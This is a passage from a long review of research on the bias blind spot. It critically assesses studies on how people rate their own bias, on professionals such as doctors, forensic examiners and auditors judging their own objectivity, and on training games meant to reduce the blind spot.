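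The results for ability conflict with those of West and colleagues, who found a positive correlation with the Cognitive Reflection Test. The choice of biases does not seem to explain the conflict. West and colleagues asked about reasoning errors and Scopelliti and colleagues mostly about social biases, but Mandel and colleagues used Scopelliti and colleagues' items in their first experiment and still found the positive correlation of 0.20. Their figure deserves more weight because they tested ability directly and had far more participants. None of these studies suggests that ability changes the blind spot by much.

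The decision-making tests, which measure skills such as ignoring money already spent, are the most direct evidence on whether people with large blind spots decide better or worse. None of the six correlations between blind spot size and test scores was significant, but all were slightly positive, with an average of 0.08. With 100 people, that average is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.3, and some of the tests were not very reliable. A larger blind spot could therefore go with slightly better decisions or be unrelated to them.

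### Comparisons and advice

Scopelliti and colleagues then looked for consequences of a large blind spot. First they asked 156 people how they compared with others at two easy activities (using a computer mouse, copying and pasting text) and two hard ones (programming, juggling). Most people think they are better than average at easy things and worse at hard ones, because they think about their own performance and forget that others also find a mouse easy and juggling hard.

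For each additional standard deviation of blind spot, people rated themselves 0.13 standard deviations higher on the easy activities and 0.14 lower on the hard ones. The researchers took this as evidence against vanity, since vain people would also rate themselves highly on hard activities such as juggling. They concluded that people with large blind spots neglect information about others.

Another possible explanation is that some people prefer the ends of a rating scale, which would give them both large gaps on the questionnaire and extreme answers about mice and juggling. The experiment can't show that anyone's comparisons were wrong, because the researchers did not measure how well people juggled.

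The second experiment was about advice. A group of 178 people guessed the weight of 30 household objects, such as a trash can and a doll house, from a picture and the object's dimensions. After each guess they saw what they believed was another participant's guess, and could change their own. The weight a person gives to advice is

weight = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 10 pounds, sees a guess of 20 and settles on 12 has moved 2 of the 10 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.2. People with blind spots one standard deviation below the mean gave advice a weight of 0.223, and those one standard deviation above the mean gave it 0.164.

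The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.001) and fits naive realism, since people who think they see things objectively have little reason to listen to someone who disagrees. But it is small compared with the error everyone made. If two strangers are equally good at guessing weights and guess independently, each should average the two guesses, giving the other person's a weight of 0.5. Even people with small blind spots gave it far less. The paper doesn't report whether people who took more advice made more accurate final guesses.

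### Who benefits from a warning?

In the last experiment, 297 people read a short article. For half of them it explained the fundamental attribution error and how to correct it, and for the rest it was about trust. They then answered nine questions that can reveal the error. The article about the error reduced it on average, but less for people with larger blind spots, and not significantly for those with blind spot scores above 2.55. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot makes bias harder to reduce.

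Their published regression supports a different reading. It gives these predicted numbers of errors out of nine:

| Blind spot score | Read about trust | Read about the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

After reading about the error, people made about 3.5 mistakes whatever the size of their blind spot. Among those who read about trust instead, people with large blind spots made fewer mistakes than people with small ones. People with large blind spots may have gained little from the article about the error because they had less to correct. They may also have ignored it, but they ended up no more biased than the people who benefited most.

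This is the best evidence in any of these studies that people who call themselves less biased can be right, though Scopelliti and colleagues do not discuss it. The relationship was fairly strong statistically (p = 0.001), but it concerns only one bias, and careless participants could have produced it. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading tends to rate themselves and others similarly, which gives them a small blind spot, and also makes more mistakes on the questions that follow. Carelessness would also lower scores on an ability test, so it might explain part of Mandel and colleagues' correlation of 0.20, even though they excluded people who failed attention checks. Carelessness does not explain the negative correlation with the Cognitive Reflection Test.

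### Feeling objective before a decision

People's belief in their own objectivity may do harm even if it is unrelated to how biased they usually are. In *I Think It, Therefore It's True* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2007), some participants rated their agreement with statements such as "My judgments are based on a logical analysis of the facts" before evaluating a job applicant. They discriminated more against women than participants who had not first thought about their objectivity. The effect was strongest among people who held gender stereotypes or had been subtly led to think of them. Uhlmann and Cohen argued that when people feel objective, they trust whatever comes to mind, including stereotypes.

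Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, ran a larger version with 1,590 people. Participants evaluated a man applying to be marketing manager at a trendy company. He was either 31 or 54, and the materials were otherwise equivalent. One group first answered the questions about objectivity. A second group first answered questions meant to make them admit some bias, such as whether "my personal biases" could influence their decisions. A control group evaluated the applicant before answering any questions.

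| Before evaluating the applicant | Aged 31 | Aged 54 | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about being objective | 4.23 | 3.95 | 0.28 |
| Questions about being biased | 4.18 | 3.97 | 0.21 |
| No questions | 4.00 | 4.07 | −0.07 |

On ratings from 1 to 6, only the people who had first answered questions about themselves preferred the younger man, and it made little difference which questions they had answered. Lindner and colleagues think both sets of questions reinforced a sense of objectivity, because 96 percent of participants agreed that they were objective and only 47 percent agreed that they could be biased.

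Two of their other results don't fit that explanation well. The questions about bias made people see themselves as slightly more biased, and the questions about objectivity did not make people feel more objective. Perhaps any questions about one's own judgement make people rely more on first impressions. A control group that answered questions on an unrelated subject would have helped to test this.

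Some participants also read a reminder that the law forbids discrimination by age, sex and other characteristics. The reminder made them rate both applicants higher (4.13 against 4.01) but did not change the preference for the younger man. It also led them to say that expertise had mattered more in their decisions and age less.

The original finding may not hold everywhere. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports that one of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, repeated with male students in Japan, produced no significant effects. None of these researchers measured the blind spot itself, so their results show at most that thinking about one's objectivity can make a decision worse, not that people with large blind spots discriminate more.

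### What a low rating of one's own bias is worth

In Mattavelli and colleagues' study, the correlation between participants' forecasts of their own bias and the actual effect was 0.05. Suppose that Anna rates herself as less biased than nine out of ten people rate themselves. At that correlation, her chance of being in the less biased half of the population is about 54 percent, compared with 50 percent if self-ratings were unrelated to actual bias. The true correlation could be as high as about 0.19, which would raise her chance to roughly 63 percent.

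Anna's rating is weak evidence because she cannot observe whether repetition makes her more likely to believe a claim. People predict their own voting much better because they usually know whether they intend to vote.

The same caution applies if Anna rates herself as very biased. West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot fell for the classic biases about as often as everyone else, and the participants whom Lindner and colleagues nudged towards admitting bias still preferred the younger applicant. Anna would learn a little more from a test of her reasoning ability, though only about some biases. To find out how much a particular bias affects her, she would have to be tested for it, or compare her past judgements with what turned out to be true.

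## Doctors, forensic experts and auditors judging their own objectivity

Few people, including professionals, ever take a test of their own bias. Yet some professions rely partly on their members' own statements of impartiality to protect other people. Patients rarely know which drug companies have bought their doctor lunch, courts rely on expert witnesses to say that their opinions are independent, and an auditor's report to investors includes the auditor's own declaration of independence. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* names medicine, investing, law and human resources as settings in which people show a blind spot. In all four, one person's judgement can harm other people's finances, health or liberty, and they usually can't check how she reached it.

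### Doctors and drug companies

In a survey of 105 trainee doctors by Michael Steinman and colleagues (2001), 61 percent said that drug companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent thought that other doctors were equally unaffected. Jason Dana and George Loewenstein (2003) included the survey in their review of the evidence on drug companies' gifts, *A Social Science Perspective on Gifts to Physicians From Industry*.

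The two answers conflict, but Steinman and colleagues did not check what the trainees prescribed, so the answers can't show whether the trainees misjudged themselves or their colleagues.

In a 2002 survey by the magazine Medical Economics, 71 percent of the doctors who replied did not think that accepting gifts, trips and hospitality reduced their objectivity, according to Dennis Murray, an editor there. Many found the suggestion insulting, and one replied, "I prescribe based on science and my experience".

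A doctor who says she follows the evidence may be describing her thinking accurately. Dana and Loewenstein argue, from experiments on self-serving bias, that a stake in the outcome changes how people seek and weigh evidence. A doctor can therefore follow the evidence as she sees it and still end up prescribing the sponsor's drug.

Studies of prescribing are a better guide to doctors' objectivity than doctors' own opinions. James Orlowski and Leon Wateska (1992) tracked a hospital's use of two drugs after each manufacturer had paid for ten of the hospital's doctors to attend a symposium at a holiday resort. Most of the doctors said beforehand that the trip would not change what they prescribed. The hospital's use of one drug then more than tripled, and use of the other more than doubled. The doctors may have learned something useful at the symposia, but most had not expected their prescribing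 to change.

A much larger study, described in Slate's *Why Do Drug Reps Give Doctors Free Pens?* (2017), found a smaller effect. A team led by the economists Ian Larkin and George Loewenstein examined prescribing between 2006 and 2012 at 19 academic medical centres that restricted visits from drug sales representatives. The promoted drugs had made up about 19 percent of prescriptions in their classes. After the restrictions, that share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to prescribing by similar doctors elsewhere. The fall was statistically significant at only 9 of the 19 centres, and because the policies covered sales visits as well as gifts, the study can't isolate the effect of gifts.

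Even so, the size of the effect helps to explain why doctors feel unaffected. If sales visits accounted for 1.67 of every 19 prescriptions for promoted drugs, doctors would have written the other 17 or so anyway. A doctor who reviewed her prescriptions one at a time would find a medical reason for each, and for most she would be right that the visit made no difference. The influence shows up only when someone compares thousands of prescriptions with what similar doctors wrote. She also doesn't get a bill that might lead her to reconsider because, as Slate points out, the patient or the insurer pays for a needlessly expensive drug.

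### Forensic experts

Forensic examiners do work such as comparing fingerprints, handwriting or bullets for the police and the courts. Jeff Kukucka, Saul Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 of them in 21 countries. About 71 percent agreed that cognitive bias was a cause for concern in the forensic sciences as a whole, 52 percent that it was a concern in their own speciality, and 26 percent that it influenced their own judgements.

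Kukucka and colleagues see a blind spot in these answers, but the answers contradict each other less than the trainee doctors' did. If bias influences one examiner in four, courts have reason to worry about forensic science, so the 71 percent and the 26 percent could both be right. To show that examiners misjudge themselves, researchers need to know how many are actually influenced by bias.

Surveys of psychologists and psychiatrists who assess people for the courts have the same limitation. These evaluators advise on questions such as whether a defendant is fit to stand trial, where judges follow their advice more than 90 percent of the time. Zapf, Kukucka and colleagues (2018) surveyed evaluators in 39 countries and found that 78 percent thought bias influenced their peers, while 52 percent thought it influenced their own work. More experienced evaluators were less likely to see bias as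 a concern in their own judgements. Experience may have made them less biased or only more confident.

Zappala, Reed and colleagues (2018), in *Anything You Can Do, I Can Do Better*, also found a blind spot among 80 evaluators, who strongly believed that looking inward is a good way to reduce bias. The researchers tried to weaken that belief, but their attempt had no effect.

Ignorance of the research doesn't seem to be the main problem. MacLean, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Forensic Clinicians’ Understanding of Bias*, gave 120 American psychologists with forensic interests a list of real biases, including the bias blind spot, and invented ones, such as the "sutter effect". Participants had 25 seconds to say which they knew, to stop them from looking the terms up, and then answered multiple-choice questions about the real ones. Most knew the real biases and could tell them from the invented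 ones. Yet nearly all the participants endorsed introspection as an effective way to reduce bias.

Only 17 percent of the psychologists MacLean and colleagues invited took part in the survey. Those who did were probably more interested in bias than the rest, so the survey may overstate how much the profession knows about bias. It is less likely to overstate how much psychologists trust introspection, because those interested in research on bias should, if anything, trust it less.

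Experiments suggest that bias affects many of these evaluators. MacLean and colleagues describe one by Daniel Murrie and others (2013), who trained forensic evaluators to use two standard measures of an offender's risk and then paid them to score real offenders' files. The researchers told each evaluator, at random, that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Evaluators who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had.

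In real trials, each side can look for an expert who already agrees with it. Random assignment ruled this out in the experiment, so the two groups of evaluators differed only in which side they thought they were working for. An evaluator could not have discovered the effect by examining herself, because she scored each file once, for one side, and could not know what score she would have given for the other.

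In another experiment, by Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2017), forensic psychologists read about a patient, chose the most likely diagnosis, and then said which further piece of information they would want first to test it. Ninety-three percent asked for information that could confirm the diagnosis rather than count against it. This doesn't show that they would ignore contrary evidence, because they chose only what to look at first and might have gone on to look at the rest. The figure can't be compared directly with the 52 percent in the survey by Zapf and colleagues, since the questions and participants were different.

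### Police and the people who watch them

Police officers also testify about what they saw, and jurors must decide how much to trust that testimony. In *Objectivity is a Myth for You but Not for Me or Police*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2018) studied whether members of the public think officers see and remember crimes more objectively than other people do.

Participants imagined themselves, an average American or an average police officer witnessing a robbery, an assault or a stabbing from 30 feet away. They then imagined the same person watching body-camera and surveillance-camera recordings of the crime. After each scene they rated statements such as "Others should completely trust my memory for the event" from 1 to 9, where 5 meant "unsure". The table gives the memory ratings from the second, larger experiment, which had 203 participants. Higher numbers mean a more complete and objective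 memory.

| Who witnesses the crime | Live | Body-worn camera | Surveillance camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American | 4.65 | 5.56 | 5.42 |
| Oneself | 5.36 | 6.23 | 6.10 |
| Average police officer | 5.63 | 6.04 | 5.99 |

Participants rated their own memory 0.69 points higher than the average American's, and the officer's 0.68 points higher. Ratings of how well each person would understand the event showed much the same pattern. So participants saw police officers as less prone to bias than the average American, a view people usually hold only of themselves. In the first experiment, with 84 people, participants who identified strongly with the police rated officers as less biased than themselves. The larger sample did not show this link, although people who thought the police act fairly still rated officers more highly.

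Jones and colleagues say that people denied that biases would influence them, which slightly overstates the result. When participants imagined seeing the crime live, they rated themselves close to "unsure". They were more confident when they imagined seeing a recording, and said on average that video settles what happened in about 63 percent of cases. Jones and colleagues also cite research that gives reason for more caution, since people's attitudes to the police affect what they conclude from the same footage.

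Trust in officers' perception and memory also has little support. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues (1992) found that false information misled police officers as easily as it misled other people. Lorraine Hope and colleagues (2016) found that stress made officers' memories of an encounter involving firearms less accurate. Jones and colleagues did not test anyone's perception or memory, so their experiments show what people believe about officers, not how particular officers perform.

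### How auditors are supposed to stay impartial

A company's outside auditor checks its accounts and tells investors whether they give a fair picture. Investors need this check because managers may want the company to look healthier than it is, but managers also hire and pay the auditor. Max Bazerman and two colleagues argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that this arrangement makes real impartiality psychologically impossible. Under the American accountants' code of ethics at the time, members were supposed to be "free of conflicts of interest", although auditors' clients are the companies they judge.

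The accounting profession relies on two safeguards, independence and professional scepticism. The rules on independence cover both the auditor's state of mind and ties that other people can see, such as owning shares in the client or being married to its finance director. Regulators can forbid these ties and check for them. Independence of mind requires auditors to reach their conclusions without letting anything compromise their judgement. Outsiders cannot observe this directly, so it depends largely on auditors noticing when they are no longer impartial.

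Under the international ethics code for accountants, they must identify threats to their objectivity, such as a financial interest or a long friendship with the client, and judge how serious each one is. They must also consider whether a reasonable and informed outsider would reach the same conclusion. Usually the accountant has to imagine this outsider. In the experiment on buyers and sellers by Van Boven and colleagues, each side expected a neutral person to agree with its own price. An accountant who believes she is impartial will probably imagine that the outsider agrees with her.

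For auditors, professional scepticism means keeping a questioning mind about evidence and looking for signs that the accounts are wrong. According to Marnet, Barone and Gwilliam, auditors should test what managers tell them and never accept it on trust, past experience or good faith alone. A reviewer can see which tests an auditor ran and what documents she collected, but not how hard she looked for an innocent explanation of an odd figure.

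Audit inspectors in different parts of the world keep finding a lack of scepticism among auditors, according to a joint report by accountancy bodies described in Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *How auditors can exercise scepticism and avoid bias*. The report recommends that auditors become aware of cognitive biases. It also says that auditors may lack scepticism for other reasons, such as fear of losing the client. *Professional scepticism* (2017), by the global accountancy body ACCA, also approaches the problem through cognitive biases.

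The standards now name these biases. ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing the quality of an audit, applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022. Its guidance warns that auditors' conscious and unconscious biases can affect their judgement. Its examples include anchoring, confirmation bias, overconfidence and trusting a computer's output too readily. It suggests alerting the audit team to the situations in which bias is most likely. The ethics code has a similar list. Neither list includes the blind spot, and an auditor with a large one might think the listed biases apply mainly to her colleagues.

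### Who hires the auditor

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgements depend on whom they work for. The participants were 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, and they had an average of five years' experience. Nine later withdrew their answers.

Each auditor read five short cases in which a company proposed an accounting treatment, such as when to record revenue or how to handle research costs. The researchers chose cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into the company. All of them judged whether the company's treatment complied with the rules and what the right treatment would be.

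Auditors working for the company approved its accounting in 29 percent of cases, and those working for the investor in 21 percent (p = 0.037). Whether the accounting complies with the rules doesn't depend on which side the auditor works for, so the two groups should have approved it about equally often. The rules were unclear, so the experiment can't show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's auditors too strict.

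Those working for the company also thought the right treatment was one more favourable to it, but this result is less certain. Moore and colleagues report an F statistic of 4.07 and a p-value of 0.081, but that F would give a p-value of about 0.046. The averages and standard deviations they publish suggest a p-value of about 0.07, so chance remains a reasonable explanation for the difference.

With 130 auditors, even the 8-point difference in approvals is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 point to about 15. But several features of the experiment probably made the effect smaller than it would be in practice. The auditors only imagined their clients and had no fee or future contract at stake. The consent form they signed first was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also recently joined from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that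 shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them.

If 8 points is the right figure, and working for the company never makes an auditor stricter, then 8 of every 29 approvals, or about 28 percent, happened only because the company was the client. An auditor who approved a company's accounts and believed she would have done the same for an investor would be right about 72 percent of the time. As with the doctor's prescriptions, she could not tell which approvals were among the other 28 percent.

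### Knowing about a bias but not its size

Moore and colleagues did not ask the auditors in their experiment about their own bias. They asked those questions in two further experiments, each with 112 people who were not auditors. Participants worked in groups of four, made up of the buyer and seller of a company called E-Settle and an agent advising each of them. All four read the same information about the company.

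The agents first gave their clients public advice on the price. They then told only the experimenter what they really thought the company was worth. They had instructions to be as impartial as possible, and they earned an extra $3 if their figure was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Finally, they estimated how much their role had raised or lowered their private figure.

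| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Private valuation by sellers' agents | $17.6m | $16.5m |
| Private valuation by buyers' agents | $9.8m | $11.3m |
| Difference between them | $7.8m | $5.2m |
| Difference the agents thought their roles had caused | $1.0m | $1.8m |

The last row adds the amount by which sellers' agents thought their valuations were too high to the amount by which buyers' agents thought theirs were too low. If the two groups would otherwise have valued the company equally, the agents recognised about an eighth of their role's effect in the second experiment and about a third in the third experiment. The answer scale's limit of 3 million dollars in either direction can't explain much of the shortfall, because the average answers were far from it.

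These agents admitted some bias. When asked how strongly their role had biased their valuation, agents in the second experiment gave an average rating of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A professional might likewise sign a form admitting that she could be biased and then correct for it far too little. The agents were also poor judges of their own accuracy. In the third experiment, 57 percent chose to bet that their figure was within 1.5 million dollars of the professors', but only 25 percent of the figures were that close.

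Moore and colleagues expected financial incentives to make the bias worse. In the second experiment, some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could earn a bonus at their client's discretion. The type of payment made no significant difference to their private valuations. Even agents on a fixed fee favoured their client, though they had nothing to gain by it.

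The third experiment varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. These differences had no significant effect either, although agents who never met their client leaned towards the client by 1.4 million dollars and the others by 3.5 million (p = 0.11). Each experiment spread 56 agents over six conditions, so only very large differences would have shown up. The results suggest that merely taking someone's side is enough to distort a judgement, but they don't show that fees and friendships are harmless.

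After a series of accounting scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which increased the criminal penalties for accounting fraud. Moore and colleagues argue that such penalties assume that biased auditors know they are biased. An auditor who sincerely believes in her favourable opinion has no reason to think the law applies to her. The threat of punishment is also remote, while the client is someone she knows and the investors who might lose money are strangers.

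Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, a view they call moral seduction theory. The valuation experiments support part of this theory, since people underestimated the effect of their role. But the experiments lasted only one session, so they can't show whether professionals become more biased over years of working for the same client.

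### Auditors and their colleagues

Researchers do not seem to have measured the blind spot directly in auditors by asking them how much bias affects their own work and how much it affects other auditors' work. In the closest study, *Auditors’ self-other agreement on perceived possession of expert attributes* (2008), 43 auditors of different ranks rated how far they and their colleagues had 11 attributes of expert auditors. But those ratings concern expertise, and an expert auditor can still favour a client.

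Audit firms have older staff review the work of younger staff, so auditors' views of their colleagues matter as much as their views of themselves. *Improving Assessments of Another Auditor's Competence* reports that earlier studies found auditors' assessments of their colleagues' competence to be inaccurate and overconfident. Auditors may misjudge their colleagues' bias too.

Auditors' ratings of their own work still have some value. *Auditors’ self-assessment of engagement quality and the role of stakeholder priority* reports that, at a Big Four firm in Sweden, auditors' ratings of an audit's overall quality were related to their answers about their own conduct that threatened it. Auditors presumably know when they have cut a corner, just as the students in the 2002 surveys knew that they procrastinated. But both answers came from the same person, so the study can't show that the audits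 were as good as the auditors said. It also provides little evidence about biases that auditors don't notice.

### Could the professionals be right?

Professionals may reasonably rate themselves as less biased than average, because they have years of training and practice and their colleagues hold them to rules that other people don't have to follow. Whether the claim is plausible depends on whom they compare themselves with. All auditors could be more objective about accounts than the general public, but they can't all be more objective than the average auditor.

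There is some evidence that expertise helps. *Can expertise mitigate auditors' unintentional biases?* describes a laboratory experiment in which European auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. The researchers found that expertise reduced unconscious bias in the auditors' reports. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, neither age nor years of experience affected auditors' answers. The two results may be compatible, because more years of experience don't necessarily bring more expertise. Most of Moore and colleagues' auditors were young, with an average age of 29, so the experiment provides little evidence about senior partners.

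Even if expertise reduces bias, an individual expert can't assume it has reduced her own. She would need evidence about her judgements to show that, and the most useful kind of evidence differs between professions.

A doctor could compare her prescriptions from periods when she saw sales representatives with those from periods when she did not, and with the prescriptions of similar doctors over the same time. If the promoted drugs' share of her prescriptions did not change with the visits, she would have better grounds for confidence in her objectivity than her memory of how she reasoned. She would need a great many prescriptions, because the average effect of visits is small.

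Researchers can test forensic examiners for bias by using cases with known answers, such as two fingerprints that certainly came from the same finger, or by giving examiners an old case again without telling them. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) used the second method with five experienced fingerprint examiners, each of whom had judged years earlier that a pair of prints matched. This time the examiners heard a misleading story suggesting that the prints did not match, and four of the five changed their conclusion. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but researchers could give the same test to any examiner who claims to be immune to bias.

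Psychologists who assess defendants have a harder time checking their judgments, since nobody can look up whether a defendant was fit to stand trial. They can still compare scores from evaluators who know who hired them with scores that other evaluators give the same files without knowing. Predictions of risk are easier to check, because researchers can find out later who reoffended.

Some of an auditor's opinions can be compared with later events. A company she thought would survive may go bankrupt, and one whose accounts she approved may have to correct them. But these events are rare and have many causes, so a company's failure doesn't prove that its auditor was biased. The experiment with the five cases tests for bias more directly, because the same kind of decision comes up for different clients.

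One auditor's record is too small to show whether she favours her clients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 29 versus 21 percent, researchers would need her verdicts on about 455 borderline cases for companies that had hired her and about as many for investors. Nobody judges that many close cases under both conditions. But an accounting firm could pool the decisions of several hundred auditors to find out whether its staff as a whole favour their clients.

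## What reduces the blind spot, and what works without self-insight

An accounting firm that finds its auditors favouring their clients can help the auditors see the bias in themselves and correct for it, or it can change how they reach decisions so that the bias does less damage even if they never see it.

### Four conditions for correcting a bias

According to Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994), people can correct their own bias only if they notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and are able to adjust their judgement.

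*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) illustrates the difficulty with Ms. Green, a law firm partner who interviews a young African-American lawyer, Mr. Jones. She finds him arrogant and less than brilliant and argues against hiring him, but wonders whether his race affected her impression. To turn their example into a choice between two candidates, suppose she also interviews a white lawyer, Mr. Clark, and rates him 78 out of 100 and Mr. Jones 72.

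Ms. Green at least suspects a bias. But if she checks by thinking back to the interview, she will probably remember an answer that annoyed her and no thoughts about race, and conclude that Mr. Jones really was arrogant. Most people in her position stop there.

Wanting to be fair doesn't lead people to correct a bias when they see nothing unfair in their judgment. Stronger incentives may not help either. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, warn that they can make a bias worse when people don't know how biased they are and correct for it in the wrong way.

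Suppose Ms. Green accepts that race affected her rating. If it lowered Mr. Jones's score by 10 points, he deserved 82 and should get the job, but if it lowered his score by 2, he deserved 74 and Mr. Clark should get it. She might even get the direction wrong and decide that she had been too generous to Mr. Jones in order to seem open-minded. The blind spot can also lead people who admit a bias to underestimate it. The agents in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments recognised between an eighth and a third of their role's effect. If Ms. Green recognised a third of a 10-point bias, she would add 3 points and still choose Mr. Clark.

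She can easily adjust the number once she knows how far to move it, but it's harder for her to stop finding Mr. Jones arrogant. That impression may affect how she describes him to the other partners.

Warning people about a bias mainly helps them notice it, so the results vary. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), report that awareness removed the bias in some experiments, while in others people adjusted too little. According to Pronin's 2009 chapter, warnings fail when people understand a bias but don't realise that it works without their awareness.

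Warning people about bias can backfire. Bessarabova and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame* that people who hear a warning try to remember their own biased decisions, can't think of any, and become surer that they are unbiased.

### Teaching people that introspection misses bias

Pronin and Kugler tried to remove the blind spot by teaching students why they would not notice their own biases. The students thought the study was about how people understand scientific writing. Some read an article called "Unaware of Our Unawareness", supposedly from the journal *Science*, which described classic experiments on unconscious influences and the shortcomings of introspection. The others read an unrelated scientific article. Then, in what they believed was a separate experiment, all the students rated how prone they were to various biases compared with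 their classmates.

Students who had read the unrelated article showed the usual blind spot, and those who had read about introspection showed none. Pronin's chapter compares this lesson with the reasoning of teachers who mark essays without looking at the names. These teachers may never have noticed themselves favouring a student, but they understand that they wouldn't notice it if they did.

The students rated themselves relative to their classmates, so the result doesn't show whether they thought worse of themselves or better of their classmates. They answered soon after reading, and some may have guessed that the two studies were connected. Professionals may also be harder to persuade, since Zappala and colleagues' similar attempt with forensic evaluators failed.

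### Training games and videos

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for several longer training programmes. Morewedge and colleagues compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. Both covered the blind spot, the fundamental attribution error and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In the game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out these biases. After each level they rate their own bias, then learn how biased their decisions were.

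Of the 243 people who completed the laboratory session, 160 played the game and 83 watched the video. They answered questionnaires before and right after the training, and 196 answered them again eight weeks later. The blind spot shrank by d = 0.98 right after the game and by d = 0.49 right after the video. Most of the reduction remained at eight weeks.

The game took about twice as long as the video, which could explain its advantage. But *Serious Efforts at Bias Reduction* compared a different game with a video, both 30 minutes long, and the game again did better on the same three biases.

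Bessarabova and colleagues ran three experiments with 703, 620 and 626 students on another game, MACBETH, in which players are intelligence analysts who try to prevent terrorist attacks and lose points for biased decisions. They varied whether the game explained the biases, when it gave feedback, whether people played alone or with a partner, and how long and how often they played. Few of these variations consistently affected the blind spot. In each experiment, it was 26 to 33 percent smaller after the last session than before training, and 37 to 41 percent smaller eight weeks later.

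Neither team had an untrained group, but Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) did, in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Business students at HEC Paris chose when to play *Missing*, so some had played it and others had not when they filled in the fourteen-item blind spot scale. Trained students scored 0.88 on average, about 31 percent lower than the untrained students' 1.27.

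The table gives the size of each reduction. For MACBETH, the d values come from the published test statistics.

| Training | People measured | Compared with | Time since training | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morewedge and colleagues, game | 130 | their scores before training | 8 weeks | 0.89 |
| Morewedge and colleagues, video | 66 | their scores before training | 8 weeks | 0.49 |
| Bessarabova and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 498 | their scores before training | 8 weeks | 0.31 |
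| Bessarabova and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 407 | their scores before training | 8 weeks | 0.31 |
| Bessarabova and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 326 | their scores before training | 8 weeks | 0.29 |
| Sellier and colleagues, game | 225 | untrained students | up to 52 days | 0.50 |

The last value compares two groups instead of the same people at two times, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

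The game *Missing* seems to have reduced the blind spot more than the game MACBETH did. The less reliable questionnaire used to test MACBETH can't fully explain the difference, because Bessarabova and colleagues used many more items in their third experiment and still found a small effect. *Missing* may have done better because players rated their own bias and then saw the result, which gave them feedback on the blind spot itself.

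Training may not explain all of the improvement in the first five rows. People who answer similar questions for the third time may rate themselves and others more evenly, and the training had told them the right answer. In the first MACBETH experiment, players who only lost points for biased decisions improved about as much as those who also received explanations. Either losing points is enough, or something other than the lessons reduced the scores. In addition, a third of the students in the third experiment had dropped out by the eighth week.

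Both groups in the Paris study answered the scale only once, so the result avoids the problem of repeated questions. It is the best evidence that training can shrink the blind spot for weeks, although the students chose their own training dates.

### Admitting a bias and judging better

Pronin asked in 2007 whether people who come to admit their biases then do anything to correct them. Sellier and colleagues partly answered this by also testing the judgement of the students in Paris. In one of their ordinary classes, with no mention of the game, the students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student led a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race and risk an expensive engine failure, or to withdraw at a guaranteed cost. Students could see that the engine was almost sure to fail at that day's temperature only if they compared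 two separate graphs.

Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2 percent chose to race, compared with 58.8 percent of the 182 trained ones. Sellier and colleagues describe trained students as 29 percent less likely to choose wrongly, but the reduction in these percentages is 19 percent, or 13 percentage points. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be between about 2 and 25 points.

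The trained students also scored slightly higher on a test of cognitive reflection, so they might have been better decision-makers to begin with. To check this, Sellier and colleagues looked only at students who had trained within a day before or after the case. Half of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 86 percent of those who had not yet trained, but this comparison included only 50 students.

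The training reduced students' bias blind spot and improved their decisions on the case, but the smaller blind spot may not have caused the better decisions. The game also taught students to look for evidence against their first idea. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (1.45 versus 2.07), which suggests that this lesson helped, though students may have written their arguments to justify a decision they had already made.

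The earlier experiment by Morewedge and colleagues has the same limitation. Confirmation bias fell along with the blind spot, by d = 0.58 eight weeks after the game, and it fell even on types of problem the game had not covered. But the players had practised avoiding confirmation bias as well as learning that they had it. Recognising biases was not enough by itself. Right after the training, people who had watched the video were better than players at telling the three biases apart (69 out of 100 against 59), yet they showed more bias.

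Awareness of one particular bias may do more. Pronin's chapter cites an experiment by Leanne Son Hing and colleagues (2002), who made people with strong unconscious prejudice aware of it. These people then behaved with less prejudice than those who had little to begin with. Unlike some biases, racial prejudice has an obvious direction, so someone who notices it knows which way to adjust.

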